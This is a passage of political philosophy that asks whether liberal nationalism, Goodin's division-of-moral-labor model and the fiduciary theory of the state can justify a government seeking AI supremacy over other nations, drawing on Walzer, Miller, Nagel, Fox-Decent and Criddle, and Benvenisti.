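McMahan distinguishes two kinds of nationalism. Particularist nationalists restrict their claims to their own nation. The crudest of them believe that they may favor their own people and that everyone else has a duty to submit to them, a view McMahan dismisses as not worth discussing. Universalist nationalists believe that, with perhaps a few exceptions, people everywhere may value and favor their own nation. Lichtenberg thinks a rational nationalist has to be a universalist, because a person who claims rights for her nation must grant them to any nation in a similar position.

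A nationalist can be a universalist without being moderate, for example by holding that every nation may do anything at all to foreigners for the sake of its own people. This view treats all nations alike, but McMahan finds it implausibly extreme, and Miller's limits rule it out.

*Nation and Universe* (Walzer 1989) gives a fuller account of what nations owe each other. The political theorist Michael Walzer takes his model from the prophet Amos. In Amos, God asks the Israelites whether he didn't also bring the Philistines out of Caphtor and the Syrians out of Kir. On Walzer's reading, each people has its own liberation, and none is the pattern for the rest. He calls this view reiterative universalism because, on this view, people make similar claims again and again, each on their own behalf. A father may treat his children as special, but he has to recognize that they are special only to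 him and that other children are special to their own parents.

Walzer judges a nationalism by its attitudes and conduct toward other nations, not by how admirable its culture is. His test is how it treats "the 'nation' that comes next". People who have just won independence often refuse it to the next group that asks, and he gives Turkey's treatment of the Armenians and Nigeria's treatment of the Ibos as examples of failure.

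The same kind of test can apply to governments' claims about AI. A claim to national advantage passes the reiteration test if it remains acceptable when every nation makes it. How strict the test is depends on what "acceptable" means. If it means that every nation must be able to succeed at once, the test is too strict, since it would rule out trying to win the World Cup. But requiring only that every nation be free to try is too lax, since even the view that nations may do anything to each other would pass.

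Liberal nationalists can avoid both mistakes by returning to why they value nations. They want their own people to have a home in the world and govern themselves, and they grant that other peoples have the same interest. So they should accept a nation's claim if the nations that lose out were treated fairly and still have an adequate measure of self-determination. This also explains why it isn't enough to justify a claim by showing that agent-relative reasons can conflict without contradiction. Two governments can both have reason to seek the same prize even when it is the wrong kind of prize for nations to compete for.

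### Three national aims for AI

Suppose Indonesia wants its own AI industry, with models that work well in its languages and data centers on its soil. Every country can want this without wronging the others, though many would have to pool their money with neighbors to afford it. Liberal nationalism also gives them a reason to want it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a nation that is legally sovereign but depends wholly on a neighbor for its subsistence, and the neighbor uses that dependence to determine what the nation does. Such a nation is not self-determining. A country whose hospitals, tax office and army all ran on one foreign company's AI could end up in much the same position. Walzer also expects people to use even universal technologies differently from place to place, which is easier if they have some control over them. Self-reliance is therefore compatible with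 the equal claims of other nations, unless a country pursues it unfairly, for instance by buying up scarce chips it doesn't need so that others can't have them.

A lead in exports is harder to reconcile with other nations' equal claims, because only one country can sell the most AI. But even a country far behind can still buy what it needs, tax and regulate it, and try to do better later. Its people lose some income and perhaps some pride, but they still govern themselves. An export lead is therefore compatible with equal claims as long as the leader trades on fair terms, but not if it exploits its customers' dependence by threatening to switch off their systems in order to dictate their foreign policy. The American hope that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards falls somewhere in between. How acceptable it is depends on whether other countries can refuse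 those standards and still get by.

The liberal nationalist case for AI supremacy fails because once one nation has supremacy, the others govern themselves only for as long as it lets them. An Indonesian who values self-determination can't accept that every nation may seek this power, because she would be accepting that some foreign government may come to decide whether Indonesians govern themselves. The fact that only one nation can have supremacy isn't enough to explain the failure, since only one nation can be the top exporter, yet every nation may try to be.

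Under AI supremacy, nobody else could make the leader keep treating other nations well. A defender might say that a benevolent leader would leave them alone, and Walzer provides some support by allowing that a multinational empire, though undemocratic, is consistent with reiterative universalism if it lets each nation live in its own way. Nations that only wanted to preserve their language and customs might do well enough under such an empire. But Walzer's concession applies only while the empire behaves well. In her interview with Roell, Tamir compared states to people who want to work with others without losing their autonomy: "we don't want someone to take over the world". She added that nations need enough power to make a difference before they can cooperate.

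The leader might also be a good influence. Walzer discusses nations that dominate others in order to bring them civilization, communism or democracy. He accepts that some of their agents are sincere, but objects that they treat the people they rule as unable to shape their own lives. Lichtenberg makes a related point with a thought experiment in which the loveliest culture you can imagine is the only one on Earth. She finds this unattractive, and thinks a world with many ways of life is better than a world with one, however good. A supreme power wouldn't have to impose a single culture, but nobody could stop it if it tried.

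### Unequal outcomes and an expansionist rival

Nationalists can answer that an equal right to compete doesn't require equal outcomes. Miller imagines two societies, one of which limits its economic growth, perhaps to protect the environment, while the other grows as fast as it can. Later generations in the first society will be relatively poor even though they had no part in the decision. Because generations overlap, nobody could prevent this without also shielding the people who made the decision from its effects. So anyone who wants nations to make real choices must accept inequality between them. Miller (2008) accepts even large inequalities, provided they come from nations' own choices and not from violations of rights or exploitative terms. Similarly, if one country spends its money on AI while its neighbors spend theirs on earlier retirement, the neighbors have little reason to complain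 that it has better AI.

This is a good defense of a lead in exports, but it doesn't justify supremacy. Miller defends inequality that results from self-determination, whereas supremacy would let one nation take self-determination away from the rest. A country that regrets its slow growth can vote for a different policy next year, but if it regrets having fallen behind a supreme power, that power can stop it from catching up. Most countries also didn't choose to be in this position, since they never had a chance of gaining supremacy themselves.

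The nationalist's appeal to self-defense is much harder to dismiss. Suppose that a government means to rule its neighbors and will soon have AI that lets it. If the only country able to stop it holds back, that protects nobody's self-determination, because the expansionist government will then have a lead that no one can resist. Walzer himself permits nations to interfere forcibly with each other when lives and liberties are under threat. The nationalist can therefore make the narrower claim that a nation may seek supremacy if nothing less will stop another state from using supremacy to conquer. This claim passes the reiteration test because all nations can accept it. Even those with no chance of gaining supremacy themselves may need another nation to act on it.

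It is also much more demanding than official statements about dominance. A government that relies on it needs good evidence that its rival is expansionist, and it will be judging its own case. Walzer observes that new nations often fear their minorities more than they need to, and old nations can surely make the same mistake about their rivals. He admires the philosopher Martin Buber, who in 1929 asked fellow Zionists why, knowing that their own national movement was real, they assumed that the Arabs' was artificial. American officials who know that they seek a lead partly out of fear could ask whether their Chinese counterparts do too. If both governments are mainly afraid, neither one's pursuit of a lead is good evidence that it plans a conquest.

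The government must also have no gentler way to stop the rival. Walzer says the classic answer to domination is for the weaker parties to band together and create a state to restrain the strong. He thinks this works better within a country than between countries, because nations lack a common culture and would suspect that a universal state was some powerful nation's project. But an alliance against one expansionist rival needs much less agreement than a universal state.

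Even when both conditions hold, self-defense justifies only a lead over the rival, not the lead over every country that supremacy involves. Kenya and Japan would lose the power to resist the leader even though neither had threatened it. If the leader can't get ahead of its rival without getting ahead of them too, it owes them more than a promise of good behavior. It could, for example, let them inspect its most powerful systems or share control over how those systems are used. It would also have to give up its supremacy once the danger had passed. The American plan of July 2025 has no such end point, since it aims to "achieve and maintain" unchallenged dominance.

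## Special duties as a division of moral labor

Goodin (1988), in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, starts from what everyone owes to everyone, whereas liberal nationalists start from the nation and then limit what it may do for its members. He asks why governments should look after their own citizens, and answers that each person needs somebody to look after them and that dividing the job among states is a practical way to do it. If he is right, a government's duty to its citizens is only its share of a duty to people everywhere. That makes it much harder to defend Premise 4, that the duty to citizens outweighs the costs and risks to foreigners.

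### When states must treat foreigners better

Goodin points out that established law often requires states to treat foreigners better than their own citizens, though people usually assume that special treatment for compatriots means better treatment. He uses the law as a rough guide to settled moral convictions and prefers customary law because it reflects the judgment of many people over a long time.

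A government may draft its citizens even if they live abroad, but a long-standing rule of international law forbids drafting foreigners, even those who live in the country. The United States has still drafted permanent residents. A government may also tax citizens who live overseas, but not foreigners who live and earn their money there. Britain could requisition a British ship in Dutch waters to supply troops in the South Atlantic, but it could not requisition a Dutch ship in British waters except in an extreme emergency.

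In other examples, a state may harm its own citizens in ways it may not harm foreigners. It may dam a river that lies wholly within its territory, even if citizens downstream lose water, but if the river crosses a border, it may not deprive the foreigners downstream of water. It may let a factory's fumes damage its citizens' health and property, but not if the fumes drift into the next country. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act capped the liability of nuclear plant operators at $560 million. Goodin notes that if a reactor in Detroit had melted down as Chernobyl's did and contaminated Canada, international law would not have recognized the cap as a limit on what Canadians could recover. An injured Canadian could therefore have had a stronger legal claim than an American who lived next to the plant.

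These examples count against the idea that special relationships merely magnify duties people already have. On this view, letting anyone starve is wrong and letting a relative starve is worse. If citizenship magnified duties in this way, it would strengthen both a government's duty to help its citizens and its duty not to harm them. Governments do have stronger duties to help citizens, such as protecting them from attack abroad, but their duties not to harm citizens seem, if anything, weaker than their duties not to harm foreigners.

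The idea that special relationships *multiply* duties, by creating new ones, has the same problem. Goodin has no duty to let Dick Merelman live in his house until they sign a lease. Citizenship could likewise create claims to a pension or a vote that foreigners never had. But a relationship that creates duties should create some duties not to harm, as a contract does when it forbids a supplier to cut off raw materials. It is hard to see how adding duties could cancel the duty not to pollute someone's air.

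The legal examples are also relevant to who should bear the burdens of national AI programs. A government that needs land, money and electricity for such a program may demand them from its own people on terms it couldn't impose on foreigners. The special relationship is thus a reason to place the burdens of protection on compatriots, whereas in premise 4 it serves to justify placing burdens on foreigners.

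### Why mutual benefit is not enough

Someone could try to save both ideas by treating the state as a mutual-benefit society, in which citizens get extra help from each other and accept extra burdens in return, such as taxes and conscription. Foreigners get none of the benefits, so they shouldn't have to bear the burdens. With enough ingenuity, even the dammed river and the dirty air can be counted as parts of a package that leaves every member better off.

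Goodin objects that states don't choose their members as such a society would. Foreign workers who spend decades in a country often contribute more than they take out, yet many states deny them the full benefits of membership. Some people born with severe disabilities will always receive more from their compatriots than they contribute, but states include them anyway, and hardly anyone thinks this is a mistake. A defender can't explain their inclusion as insurance, because people born without such a disability have no reason to insure against being born with one.

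Reciprocity, which McMahan offers as one ground of national duties, may explain part of what citizens owe each other, but it can't explain why the state has to protect those who have nothing to give back. A defender might reply that borders are a simple though imperfect way to identify people who benefit each other. But a government could easily correct the clearest errors, and most people would be horrified if it tried to do so by withdrawing protection from disabled citizens.

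### Lifeguards, doctors and states

Goodin proposes an "assigned responsibility model", in which special duties are general duties that a community has assigned to particular people. If a swimmer is drowning and only one person is close enough to help, the general duty to save lives falls on that person. Now suppose hundreds of people are watching from the beach and none is obviously closer or a stronger swimmer. If they all plunge in, they will get in each other's way and several may drown. It is much better to have a lifeguard. She has a special duty to the swimmer because her job is to carry out a duty that everyone on the beach shares.

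Hospitals divide up their work for similar reasons. Patients do better with a doctor of their own than they would if every doctor split her time among all of them, because no doctor can keep track of that many cases. Even a mediocre doctor who knows the patient is better than many doctors who don't know the patient well.

In *Mediating Duties* (1988), as summarized in a reader's notes from 2021, the philosopher Henry Shue explains why people need to share out some duties and not others. Everyone can refrain from attacking everyone else, so everyone can owe that duty to all others. But nobody can feed every hungry child, so a child's right to food can't mean that each adult has a duty to feed her. Even the right not to be attacked is expensive to guarantee, since a community has to pay for protection. Someone therefore has to assign the job of defending people against AI-enabled attacks, even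 though the right it protects is only a right to be left alone.

Goodin thinks national borders assign each state responsibility for the welfare of its own citizens, so it may ask some of them to make sacrifices that help citizens as a group prosper. It has no such responsibility for foreigners and ordinarily only has to avoid injuring them. This account explains conscription better than it explains the liability cap, which may have done more for power companies than for the public. It also covers disabled citizens, because a state cannot drop them for being expensive, just as a doctor cannot drop a patient for being very ill.

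### Everyone needs a competent protector

On this model, special duties get all their moral force from general duties, so general duties can override them, at least in exceptional cases. A lifeguard should normally watch her own stretch of beach. But if her stretch is empty and a child is drowning just outside it, her job requires her to help.

Under this model, a government may favor its own people only if everyone else also has a government to plead for them. Similarly, a defense lawyer may argue as hard as she can for her client because the other side has a lawyer too. Goodin concludes in a footnote that any state wanting to put its own citizens first has a duty to make sure that everyone has "a competent protector". Swimmers who don't want to interrupt their bathing for rescues have a similar duty to appoint a lifeguard.

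Many people have no competent protector, either because they are stateless or their government can't or won't do its job. All states then share a residual responsibility for them, just as a hospital's whole medical staff is responsible for a patient who hasn't been assigned a doctor. States as a group have to give a refugee a home, though no particular state has to take her in. Until they do, it is wrong for any state to press its own citizens' claims strongly at her expense. Goodin thinks individuals should meet this responsibility largely by pushing their own governments to act. Otherwise his view might require well-off Swedes to send all their food to starving Africans and rely on the Swedish welfare state to feed their own children.

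He concludes that in the present world it is often, and perhaps usually, wrong to give compatriots priority. But his argument shows only that priority is wrong when it comes at the expense of people without a protector, and he doesn't try to measure how often that happens.

### Two countries under attack

Suppose criminals are using AI to break into hospital computer systems in two countries. Country A has AI tools that repair software flaws faster than the criminals can exploit them, and engineers who know how to use the tools. Country B has neither.

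Country A may secure its own hospitals first. Suppose a team of its engineers can secure ten hospitals a week at home but only four in country B, where they don't know the systems and need permission to touch them. Starting at home then protects more patients. A also has the authority to make its citizens pay for the work and to order its own hospitals to shut down their computers for a day, but it can't do either in B. A has this priority because it does the most good at home, and the priority ends when that is no longer true. If A's hospitals are already safe and its engineers can secure either four hospitals in B or ten online clothing stores in A, assigned responsibility doesn't justify choosing the stores.

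B's citizens lack a competent protector, so A and every other capable state share responsibility for them. Goodin says that states unable to do their job need either help or reorganization, and help is the better place to start. A could give B its finished patches for software that both countries use, which would cost A very little. Lending tools and training B's engineers would cost more, and A could fairly ask other rich countries to contribute.

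When several parties share a responsibility, it can easily go unmet. Collins's *Distributing States' Duties* lists several connections that can single out one party to act, including having caused the problem, having benefited from it, being able to fix it, and having close ties to the victim. If a mountaineer is badly hurt, perhaps the strongest member of the team should take him down, in case he needs carrying. If the injury is slight, his closest friend may be the right person. These connections can add up, so a strong climber who caused the accident and is the victim's sister has little excuse for staying behind. Similarly, if state A's companies built the AI models that criminals are using against state B, A has helped to cause B's problem and is also able to fix it.

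The helper can be a group other than a state. Miller uses similar connections to decide which nation should help, but Brooks argues in *Remedial Responsibilities Beyond Nations* that Miller overlooks other groups with a shared identity, such as the Catholic Church and perhaps the professions. An international association of security engineers, for example, could take responsibility for some of B's hospitals.

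As A's lead over other countries grows, fewer of them can help B. If only A can help, the whole duty falls on A, as it would on the only person close enough to save a drowning swimmer. A government that wants to be the only one able to stop AI-enabled attacks is also seeking, knowingly or not, sole responsibility for people whom nobody else can protect.

Suppose that A pursues its lead in ways that weaken B. It forbids its companies to sell B defensive tools, hires away B's few good engineers, and keeps quiet about flaws it finds in B's hospital software so that it can break in later if it needs to. Putting foreigners at risk like this raises a question about harm, but assigned responsibility provides a separate objection. A was free to put its own citizens first on the condition that B's citizens had a competent protector, and A is now helping to deprive them of one. A is like a lifeguard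 who takes the next beach's only rescue boat as a spare and then says that the swimmers there aren't her responsibility. She should keep watching her own beach, but she can't excuse herself by appealing to a division of labor that she has undermined.

A can regain its license either by letting B build up its defenses or by protecting B's people as seriously as it protects its own. The second option would make B something like a protectorate. Critics object that Goodin's view implies that poor countries might do well to volunteer as colonies of rich ones. He replies that this would follow only if their people had no strong interest in governing themselves and the colonial power really looked after them instead of exploiting them, and he suspects that at least one of these conditions would fail. B's citizens would have reason for the same doubts about living under A's protection.

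AI supremacy would leave people in every other country without a competent protector, because their governments couldn't resist the leader. A defender of supremacy might point out that Denmark could never have fought off a superpower alone, yet nobody says that Danes lack a competent protector. But Denmark is protected partly by its allies and by the losses an attacker would suffer, and supremacy would weaken both protections. The defender has a stronger argument if only A's lead can stop an expansionist rival, but even then A would have no reason to hold back B's defenses while pursuing that lead.

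### Poor people in the care of poor states

In another footnote, Goodin discusses Miller's objection that anyone assigning protectors for the good of all would not leave the badly off to protect each other and the well off to do the same. No sensible hospital assigns its sickest patients to its worst-equipped doctors. With AI the mismatch could be severe, since the countries with the weakest defenses may also be the least able to afford better ones.

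Goodin accepts the point but replies that it is a criticism of existing borders, not of his model. If a state lacks the resources to care for its people, his model requires others to transfer resources to it. This is a good reply, but it makes the model much less useful to a rich government. It can't cite the division of labor to justify putting its citizens first and then refuse to pay for the transfers that would make the division reasonable.

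Miller also doubts the comparison with lifeguards because, according to *David Miller's Nationalism* (Seven, 2017), a lifeguard's duty depends on a social convention of appointing lifeguards. Hardly any state received its citizens from an appointing body. The United Nations Trusteeship Council assigned some peoples to states, but Goodin thinks most assignments come from historical accident and convention, and that his argument works either way. He is right that a convention can be useful even if no one designed it, as rules about which side of the road to drive on often are. But a convention that no one agreed to deserves respect only if it works tolerably well, and Miller's main objection is that the convention assigning people to states doesn't.

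Shue offers a way to improve the assignment without redrawing borders. He thinks that dividing duties by geography made sense when people could do almost nothing for those far away, and that technology has removed this reason. That is largely true of AI defense, because A's engineers can send B a repair in seconds, though they still need B's permission to install it. He also argues that scattered individual efforts achieve little, and that international organizations and multinational companies should do part of the work. Governments could, for instance, jointly fund an agency that secures hospitals wherever the local authorities can't. Each government would then owe a definite contribution, which answers the worry that duties to foreigners would grow without limit as the world's population does. But, as Shue recognized, states haven't built most of the institutions this would require.

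Miller and Goodin disagree more deeply about how much the unprotected can demand. Miller ranks the duty to help them last among the duties that human rights create. Suppose that B's government spent its security budget on a palace. Miller can say that the people who wasted the money should be held responsible before taxpayers in A are. Goodin holds that back-up responsibilities arise whatever the reason for the failure. He has the better case here, because a patient whose doctor is drunk needs another doctor just as urgently as one whose doctor is overworked. Other states can still press B's rulers to repay the money later.

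### Loyalty and the lifeguard's job

Perhaps the most common objection to assigned responsibility is that it misdescribes why people care about their compatriots. Seven explains that, for Miller, people must value their nationality for its own sake, because a nation whose members valued it only as a useful arrangement couldn't work as a community. In Miller's example of a missing child, retold by Brooks, anyone nearby has a reason to join the search, but the parents have a further reason because the child is theirs. McMahan rejects the division-of-labor view of parents' duties for much the same reason.

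Goodin recalls one such case from the philosopher William Godwin, who imagined a fire in which you can save either your mother or a great public benefactor, and asked, "What magic is there in the pronoun 'my'?" Godwin was willing to leave his mother in the fire, and few people today would agree with him. But Goodin thinks the best arguments for this sort of partiality are about personal attachments, which help to make people who they are, and that these arguments apply only weakly to a tie among millions of strangers. He still thinks national feeling can be a good reason to draw borders around a group, if people who feel they belong together help each other more willingly.

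Seven adds that the model is meant to justify partiality, not to describe people's thinking. A doctor may grow fond of her patients, and they may get better care because of it, but her fondness isn't why they are on her list.

This won't satisfy anyone who thinks citizenship creates "underived" responsibilities, as Abizadeh and Gilabert call them in describing Scheffler's view. If it does, A would still have some reason to favor its own citizens after disabling B's defenses. But A would also owe B's citizens a replacement for the protection it had taken from them, and an underived duty to its own people wouldn't cancel that obligation.

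The complaint is more convincing about citizens than about their governments. A Dane may well help another Dane out of fellow feeling, but a defense minister's job requires her to protect her country's citizens even if she dislikes every one of them.

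## The state as a trustee for its citizens

A fiduciary is a person who holds power over someone else's affairs and must use it for that person's good. On the fiduciary theory of the state, a government holds its power in trust and may use it only on behalf of those subject to it. A defense minister, for example, must protect even people she dislikes because her office requires it. The theory supports premise 1, that a government has special duties to protect its citizens, without relying on shared culture or on Goodin's division of labor among states. It also seems to support premise 4, that this duty outweighs the burdens and risks to foreigners, since people expect a trustee to put her beneficiary ahead of everyone else.

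### Power held for someone else

Suppose a six-year-old orphan inherits an apartment building and a court appoints her aunt as trustee. The aunt has discretion because nobody can specify in advance when to repair the roof or raise the rents, and the child is vulnerable because she can neither judge these decisions nor stop them. The law therefore requires the aunt to act for the child and not for herself (a duty of loyalty) and to manage the building competently (a duty of care). She would breach the duty of loyalty by selling the building to her husband at half price, and the duty of care by forgetting to insure it.

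Governments have similar power over their citizens. Citizens can't inspect their country's missile defenses or read its intelligence on foreign AI projects, and the state forbids them to raise armies of their own. John Locke wrote in 1690 that a legislature has "only a fiduciary power to act for certain ends", a line Benvenisti (2015) quotes in *The Paradoxes of Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity*. Fox-Decent and Criddle (2018) argue in *The Internal Morality of International Law* that a state is literally a fiduciary for its people, because a fiduciary relationship exists wherever one party holds entrusted power over another's legal or practical interests. In their view, the relationship between a state and its people is a special kind with its own rules, such as human rights.

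The case for supremacy starts from the duty of loyalty. If the aunt admires a famine charity, she may give it her own savings, but giving it the child's rent would be embezzlement, even for a good cause. Similarly, a president who feels for foreigners may give them her own salary but not her citizens' safety, because it isn't hers. Suppose a rival is close to a decisive lead in AI and the president slows her own country's project to spare the rest of the world some risk. Accepting the extra danger would be generous if she alone faced it, but on this argument she breaches her duty as a trustee by accepting it for hundreds of millions of people who hadn't agreed.

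The trustee argument supports the strong claim that a government *must* seek supremacy better than any argument based on ties among citizens. It applies even to citizens who share nothing with each other, and it explains why an official can't release herself from the duty out of generosity. Tribunals have sometimes reasoned similarly. In 1905 an arbitral commission hearing a French railway company's claim against Venezuela held that the government's "first duty was to itself" and that its preservation was paramount. Benvenisti (2013) cites the case in *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* while arguing for a very different view.

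The same duties restrict how a government may pursue a lead. Under the duty of loyalty, officials may not profit from their decisions, so a minister who owned shares in AI companies, or who let those companies write the official assessment of the foreign threat, would be in the same position as the aunt who sells to her husband. Under the duty of care, a trustee may not gamble recklessly, so an aunt who staked the whole building on one promising company would breach her duty even if the company did well. A government that accepted a serious chance of disaster at home for the sake of a lead would need to show that this was prudent, not just that it meant well by its citizens.

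### What an office does not license

A trustee may not wrong other people for her beneficiary's sake. Suppose an aunt manages a rental building that an orphaned child inherited, and a rival landlord is attracting all the tenants. The aunt may not set fire to his building, because the child has no right to do so and can't pass on a right he doesn't have. The same would be true if a hundred orphans shared the inheritance. Governments are limited in the same way. Citizens have a right to defend themselves against an attacker, and their government may exercise it for them. But they have no right to disable the hospitals of a country that threatens nobody, so they can't authorize their government to do it, even by a unanimous vote.

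A defender of supremacy can reply that states do many things no citizen may do. Governments tax and imprison people, but a citizen who took a fifth of his neighbor's wages would be a thief, and one who locked a burglar in the cellar for three years would be a kidnapper. Perhaps public office gives officials rights that the citizens they serve never had.

The philosopher Thomas Nagel examined this idea in his 1978 essay *Ruthlessness in Public Life*. He agrees that public morality isn't just private morality on a larger scale. Officials may use coercion that would be wrong in private life, and they should pay more attention to overall results. In return, they must be more impartial than private people, who may favor their friends. Nagel thinks well-designed public institutions can justify these differences.

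But Nagel denies that any office frees its holder from every consideration except the national interest. Politicians sometimes talk as if considering anything else would be a breach of duty, and he points out that this is easy to believe because it also relieves them of burdensome restraints. A man who becomes a Mafia hit man doesn't acquire an obligation to kill gamblers who haven't paid their debts. A soldier can't bind himself to obey every order he might receive. Even parents can't commit themselves to their children's interests with no regard for anyone else's.

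Taxes and prisons are also poor precedents for harming foreigners. A government is justified in taxing its residents partly because they get roads and police in return, and because most of them can vote on the rates and all of them can dispute the bill in court. Foreigners whose power grid it attacks get nothing in return, and they can't vote on the attack or challenge it in court.

These limits apply to how a government gets ahead, and they still allow a trustee to compete. The aunt can renovate the building and draw tenants away from the landlord across the street, and a government can train engineers, build data centers and decline to give away what it develops. To use these limits as an objection to supremacy itself, a critic has to show that a state wrongs others just by holding such a lead, even if it won the lead fairly.

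Fox-Decent and Criddle defend a "prohibition on unilateralism", under which no party may dictate terms to another of equal standing. It rules out using people as mere means, an idea they take from Immanuel Kant. It also rules out domination, which is having arbitrary power over people, whether or not anyone ever abuses it. Since states are legal equals, the prohibition applies between them too. AI supremacy would give one state the power to dictate terms to all the others, so on this view it would be objectionable even if that state never abused the power.

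An obvious objection is that large countries can already overrun small ones, and few people think Brazil wrongs Uruguay by having a bigger army. The best reply is probably that power is arbitrary only to the extent that it is unchecked. AI supremacy would weaken the outside checks that now protect small countries such as Denmark, leaving them to rely mainly on the leading country's internal restraints.

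### Whose trustee the state is

No document names a state's beneficiaries the way the court order appointing the aunt names the child as hers. The loyalty argument for supremacy assumes that a state's beneficiaries are its citizens, but several leading defenders of the trustee theory disagree.

Fox-Decent and Criddle (2009), in *The Fiduciary Constitution of Human Rights*, hold that states have fiduciary duties to the "citizens and noncitizens subject to their power". They give a Kantian argument that each person has an equal claim to freedom, so no private person is entitled to set the terms on which others live. People therefore need a public authority strong enough to settle disputes and protect everyone equally. But an authority that nobody can resist could itself use or dominate people, so its power is rightful only if it acts on behalf of everyone subject to it.

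They use this condition to test what governments do. Health warnings on cigarette packages limit the freedom of tobacco companies, but a government can publicly explain them as something it does on behalf of everyone, including the companies' owners, whereas it can't explain torture as something it does on behalf of the person it tortures. The test also applies to foreigners. A state that holds a foreign terror suspect outside its territory has power over him, so it owes him humane treatment and due process. Refugees have a claim even on states that have never held them, because states together control nearly all the habitable land on Earth. If every state could turn a refugee away, she would be trespassing wherever she stood, and nobody could explain the division of the world into territories as something done on her behalf too.

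On this account, a state's beneficiaries are the people under its power, whether or not they are citizens. If a state that gained AI supremacy claimed authority over the rest of the world, for example by deciding which countries could train large AI models, billions of foreigners would become its beneficiaries, and it could no longer favor its citizens in how it used that authority. If it claimed no authority and relied on its strength to get its way, it would have no more right to give orders than a bully has. In either case, it could not rightfully use its power over foreigners for its citizens' benefit, which a government seeking supremacy for their sake needs to be able to do.

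The Israeli legal scholar Eyal Benvenisti goes further and regards sovereigns as trustees of humanity. He compares the old idea of sovereignty to owning a large estate surrounded by rivers or deserts, and the modern reality to owning a small apartment in a high-rise with two hundred families. Benvenisti, in *AJIL Symposium*, gives three grounds for the view:

- **Self-determination:** People can't control their own lives if foreign governments make decisions that shape them and never listen to them.
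- **Equal moral worth:** Since everyone's life matters equally, a government has to justify treating foreigners differently.
- **The shared Earth:** The planet belongs to everyone, so a state owes others an explanation for keeping part of it to itself.

The duties Benvenisti derives are modest. A state must take foreigners' interests into account, give those affected a voice in its decisions, and accommodate their interests when it loses nothing by doing so. In a catastrophe, it may have to accept some losses. It has these duties even toward countries that don't reciprocate. Beyond them, Benvenisti allows that states may have good reasons to put their own citizens first.

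### A user in Nairobi and a farmer in Bolivia

These accounts differ over which foreigners count, and AI makes the difference matter. A teacher in Nairobi might use an American company's model to plan lessons and ask about her mother's illness. She lives under Kenyan law and has never been to the United States, but the US government can affect her by giving orders to the company.

Whether the Kenyan user is subject to American power depends on what Washington orders the company to do. If it orders the company to stop serving Kenya, she loses something useful, much as she would if an airline canceled its route to Nairobi. She can turn to another supplier, and her own government still governs her. That is hardly enough to make her a beneficiary of the American state. But if Washington orders the company to hand over her conversations, or to have the model steer Kenyan users toward one candidate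 in an election, it is using state power on her directly and without her knowledge. Her position would then be a milder version of the foreign detainee's, and under Fox-Decent and Criddle's test the government would have to be able to describe the policy as something it did partly on her behalf. It plainly couldn't do so for the election scheme. Some surveillance might pass, such as a search under a judge's order for people who ask the model how to make nerve gas, since this protects her as well.

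Her case also changes if she has no other supplier, because Washington could then exert a kind of control over her just by threatening to withdraw the service.

The other case is a farmer in Bolivia who has never used AI. An accident in a foreign AI project could still kill her, for example if a system helped release a dangerous virus. The government that approved the project gives her no orders and doesn't know she exists. She is *affected* by its power without being subject to it in the ordinary sense, so Fox-Decent and Criddle's test doesn't clearly apply to her. She still has a claim, because every government has a general duty not to endanger anyone carelessly, whether or not it is a trustee.

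Benvenisti's account covers both women, since it applies to everyone a policy might affect. It would give the farmer a hearing before the government decided. The responsible agency could, for instance, publish its estimate of the danger to people abroad, invite comments from other governments, and say why it accepted or rejected them. The government would also have to take any precaution that did not burden its own people at all, such as promising to warn other countries at once if something went wrong. But a government that believes it is in a close race can say that every delay burdens its people, and it can refuse to publish anything on the grounds that its rival would read it. Benvenisti's minimal duties would therefore protect the farmer least when haste was most dangerous, unless the exception for catastrophes also covers preventing them.

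McCrudden, in *AJIL Symposium*, thinks that these duties rest on weak foundations and extend too far. He objects that Benvenisti never explains why people have equal moral worth, so readers can't tell what follows from it. He finds no historical evidence that humanity ever gave states their territory on conditions. He also notes that the duties would apply to nearly everything a government does, and would bind weak states as well as strong ones, so Haiti would have obligations to Americans. McCrudden would prefer to base duties to outsiders on a state's own long-term interests, its promises, or its membership in a shared community such as Europe.

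The historical objection is sound, but Benvenisti could drop the history and argue that exclusive control of land needs a justification acceptable to the people it excludes. The point about Haiti is less serious than it sounds, because few Haitian policies affect Americans much. McCrudden's alternatives would also leave some cases unexplained. The farmer belongs to no special community with the country that endangers her, and that country may have promised Bolivia nothing and may have little interest in her survival. Her case is much easier to explain if her life matters as much as anyone else's.

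### Climate law and the duty to cooperate

In July 2025 the idea of trusteeship gained support from an advisory opinion by the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' highest court, on what states must do about climate change. The court held that customary law, which binds states even without a treaty, requires them to prevent significant harm to the environment. It applied this duty to the climate as a whole, rejecting some participants' argument that the duty covers only direct harm across a border, like pollution flowing down a shared river.

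The duty requires a state to use all the means reasonably available to it to prevent harm, but not to succeed. Depending on the circumstances, this includes taking precautions, assessing risks, and notifying and consulting other states. The court also found a customary duty to cooperate in protecting the environment, because states acting separately may achieve little.

The opinion calls present generations, not states, "trustees of humanity" when discussing what they owe to later ones. In *Trustees of Humanity*, Benvenisti (2026) argues that the opinion supports his theory because it rejects the idea that states are responsible only to their own people and requires them to consider others. He adds that it develops the theory in ways he hadn't foreseen. He also uses the theory to answer the question of when states' obligations about greenhouse gas emissions began, which the court left open.

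The opinion has limited bearing on AI, because advisory opinions aren't binding, this one is about the environment, and the phrase concerns future generations more than foreigners alive today. The court could rely on a scientific consensus and described the risk to the climate as "indisputably established", whereas experts agree much less on how likely a catastrophic AI accident is. The procedural duties apply more easily to AI, because a state can assess a risk and consult its neighbors before anyone knows how large the risk is. An official who took these steps for the Bolivian farmer would be acting much as the court expects officials to act over emissions.

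Criddle and Fox-Decent (2026), in *Mandatory Cooperation Under International Law*, argue that states have to cooperate on matters of international concern even when no treaty requires it. They find such duties in many areas of law, including oceans, shared rivers, pollution, security and human rights. They base these duties on the legal equality of states. When a decision affects matters over which several states have authority, a state that decides alone judges its own case. The states concerned must instead investigate, consult and negotiate in good faith, and turn to a mediator or court if they can't agree.

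If this duty applied to dangerous AI projects, a government would have to discuss the risks with other countries, though it wouldn't have to accept their proposals. A trustee can negotiate without betraying anyone, as the aunt does when she settles a dispute with the neighbors over a leaking pipe. But a government would break the duty if it refused on principle to discuss the risks because it was ahead. Criddle and Fox-Decent acknowledge that states have only partly lived up to such duties, and there is little reason to expect them to do better in a contest over AI.

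### Private law, empire and divided loyalty

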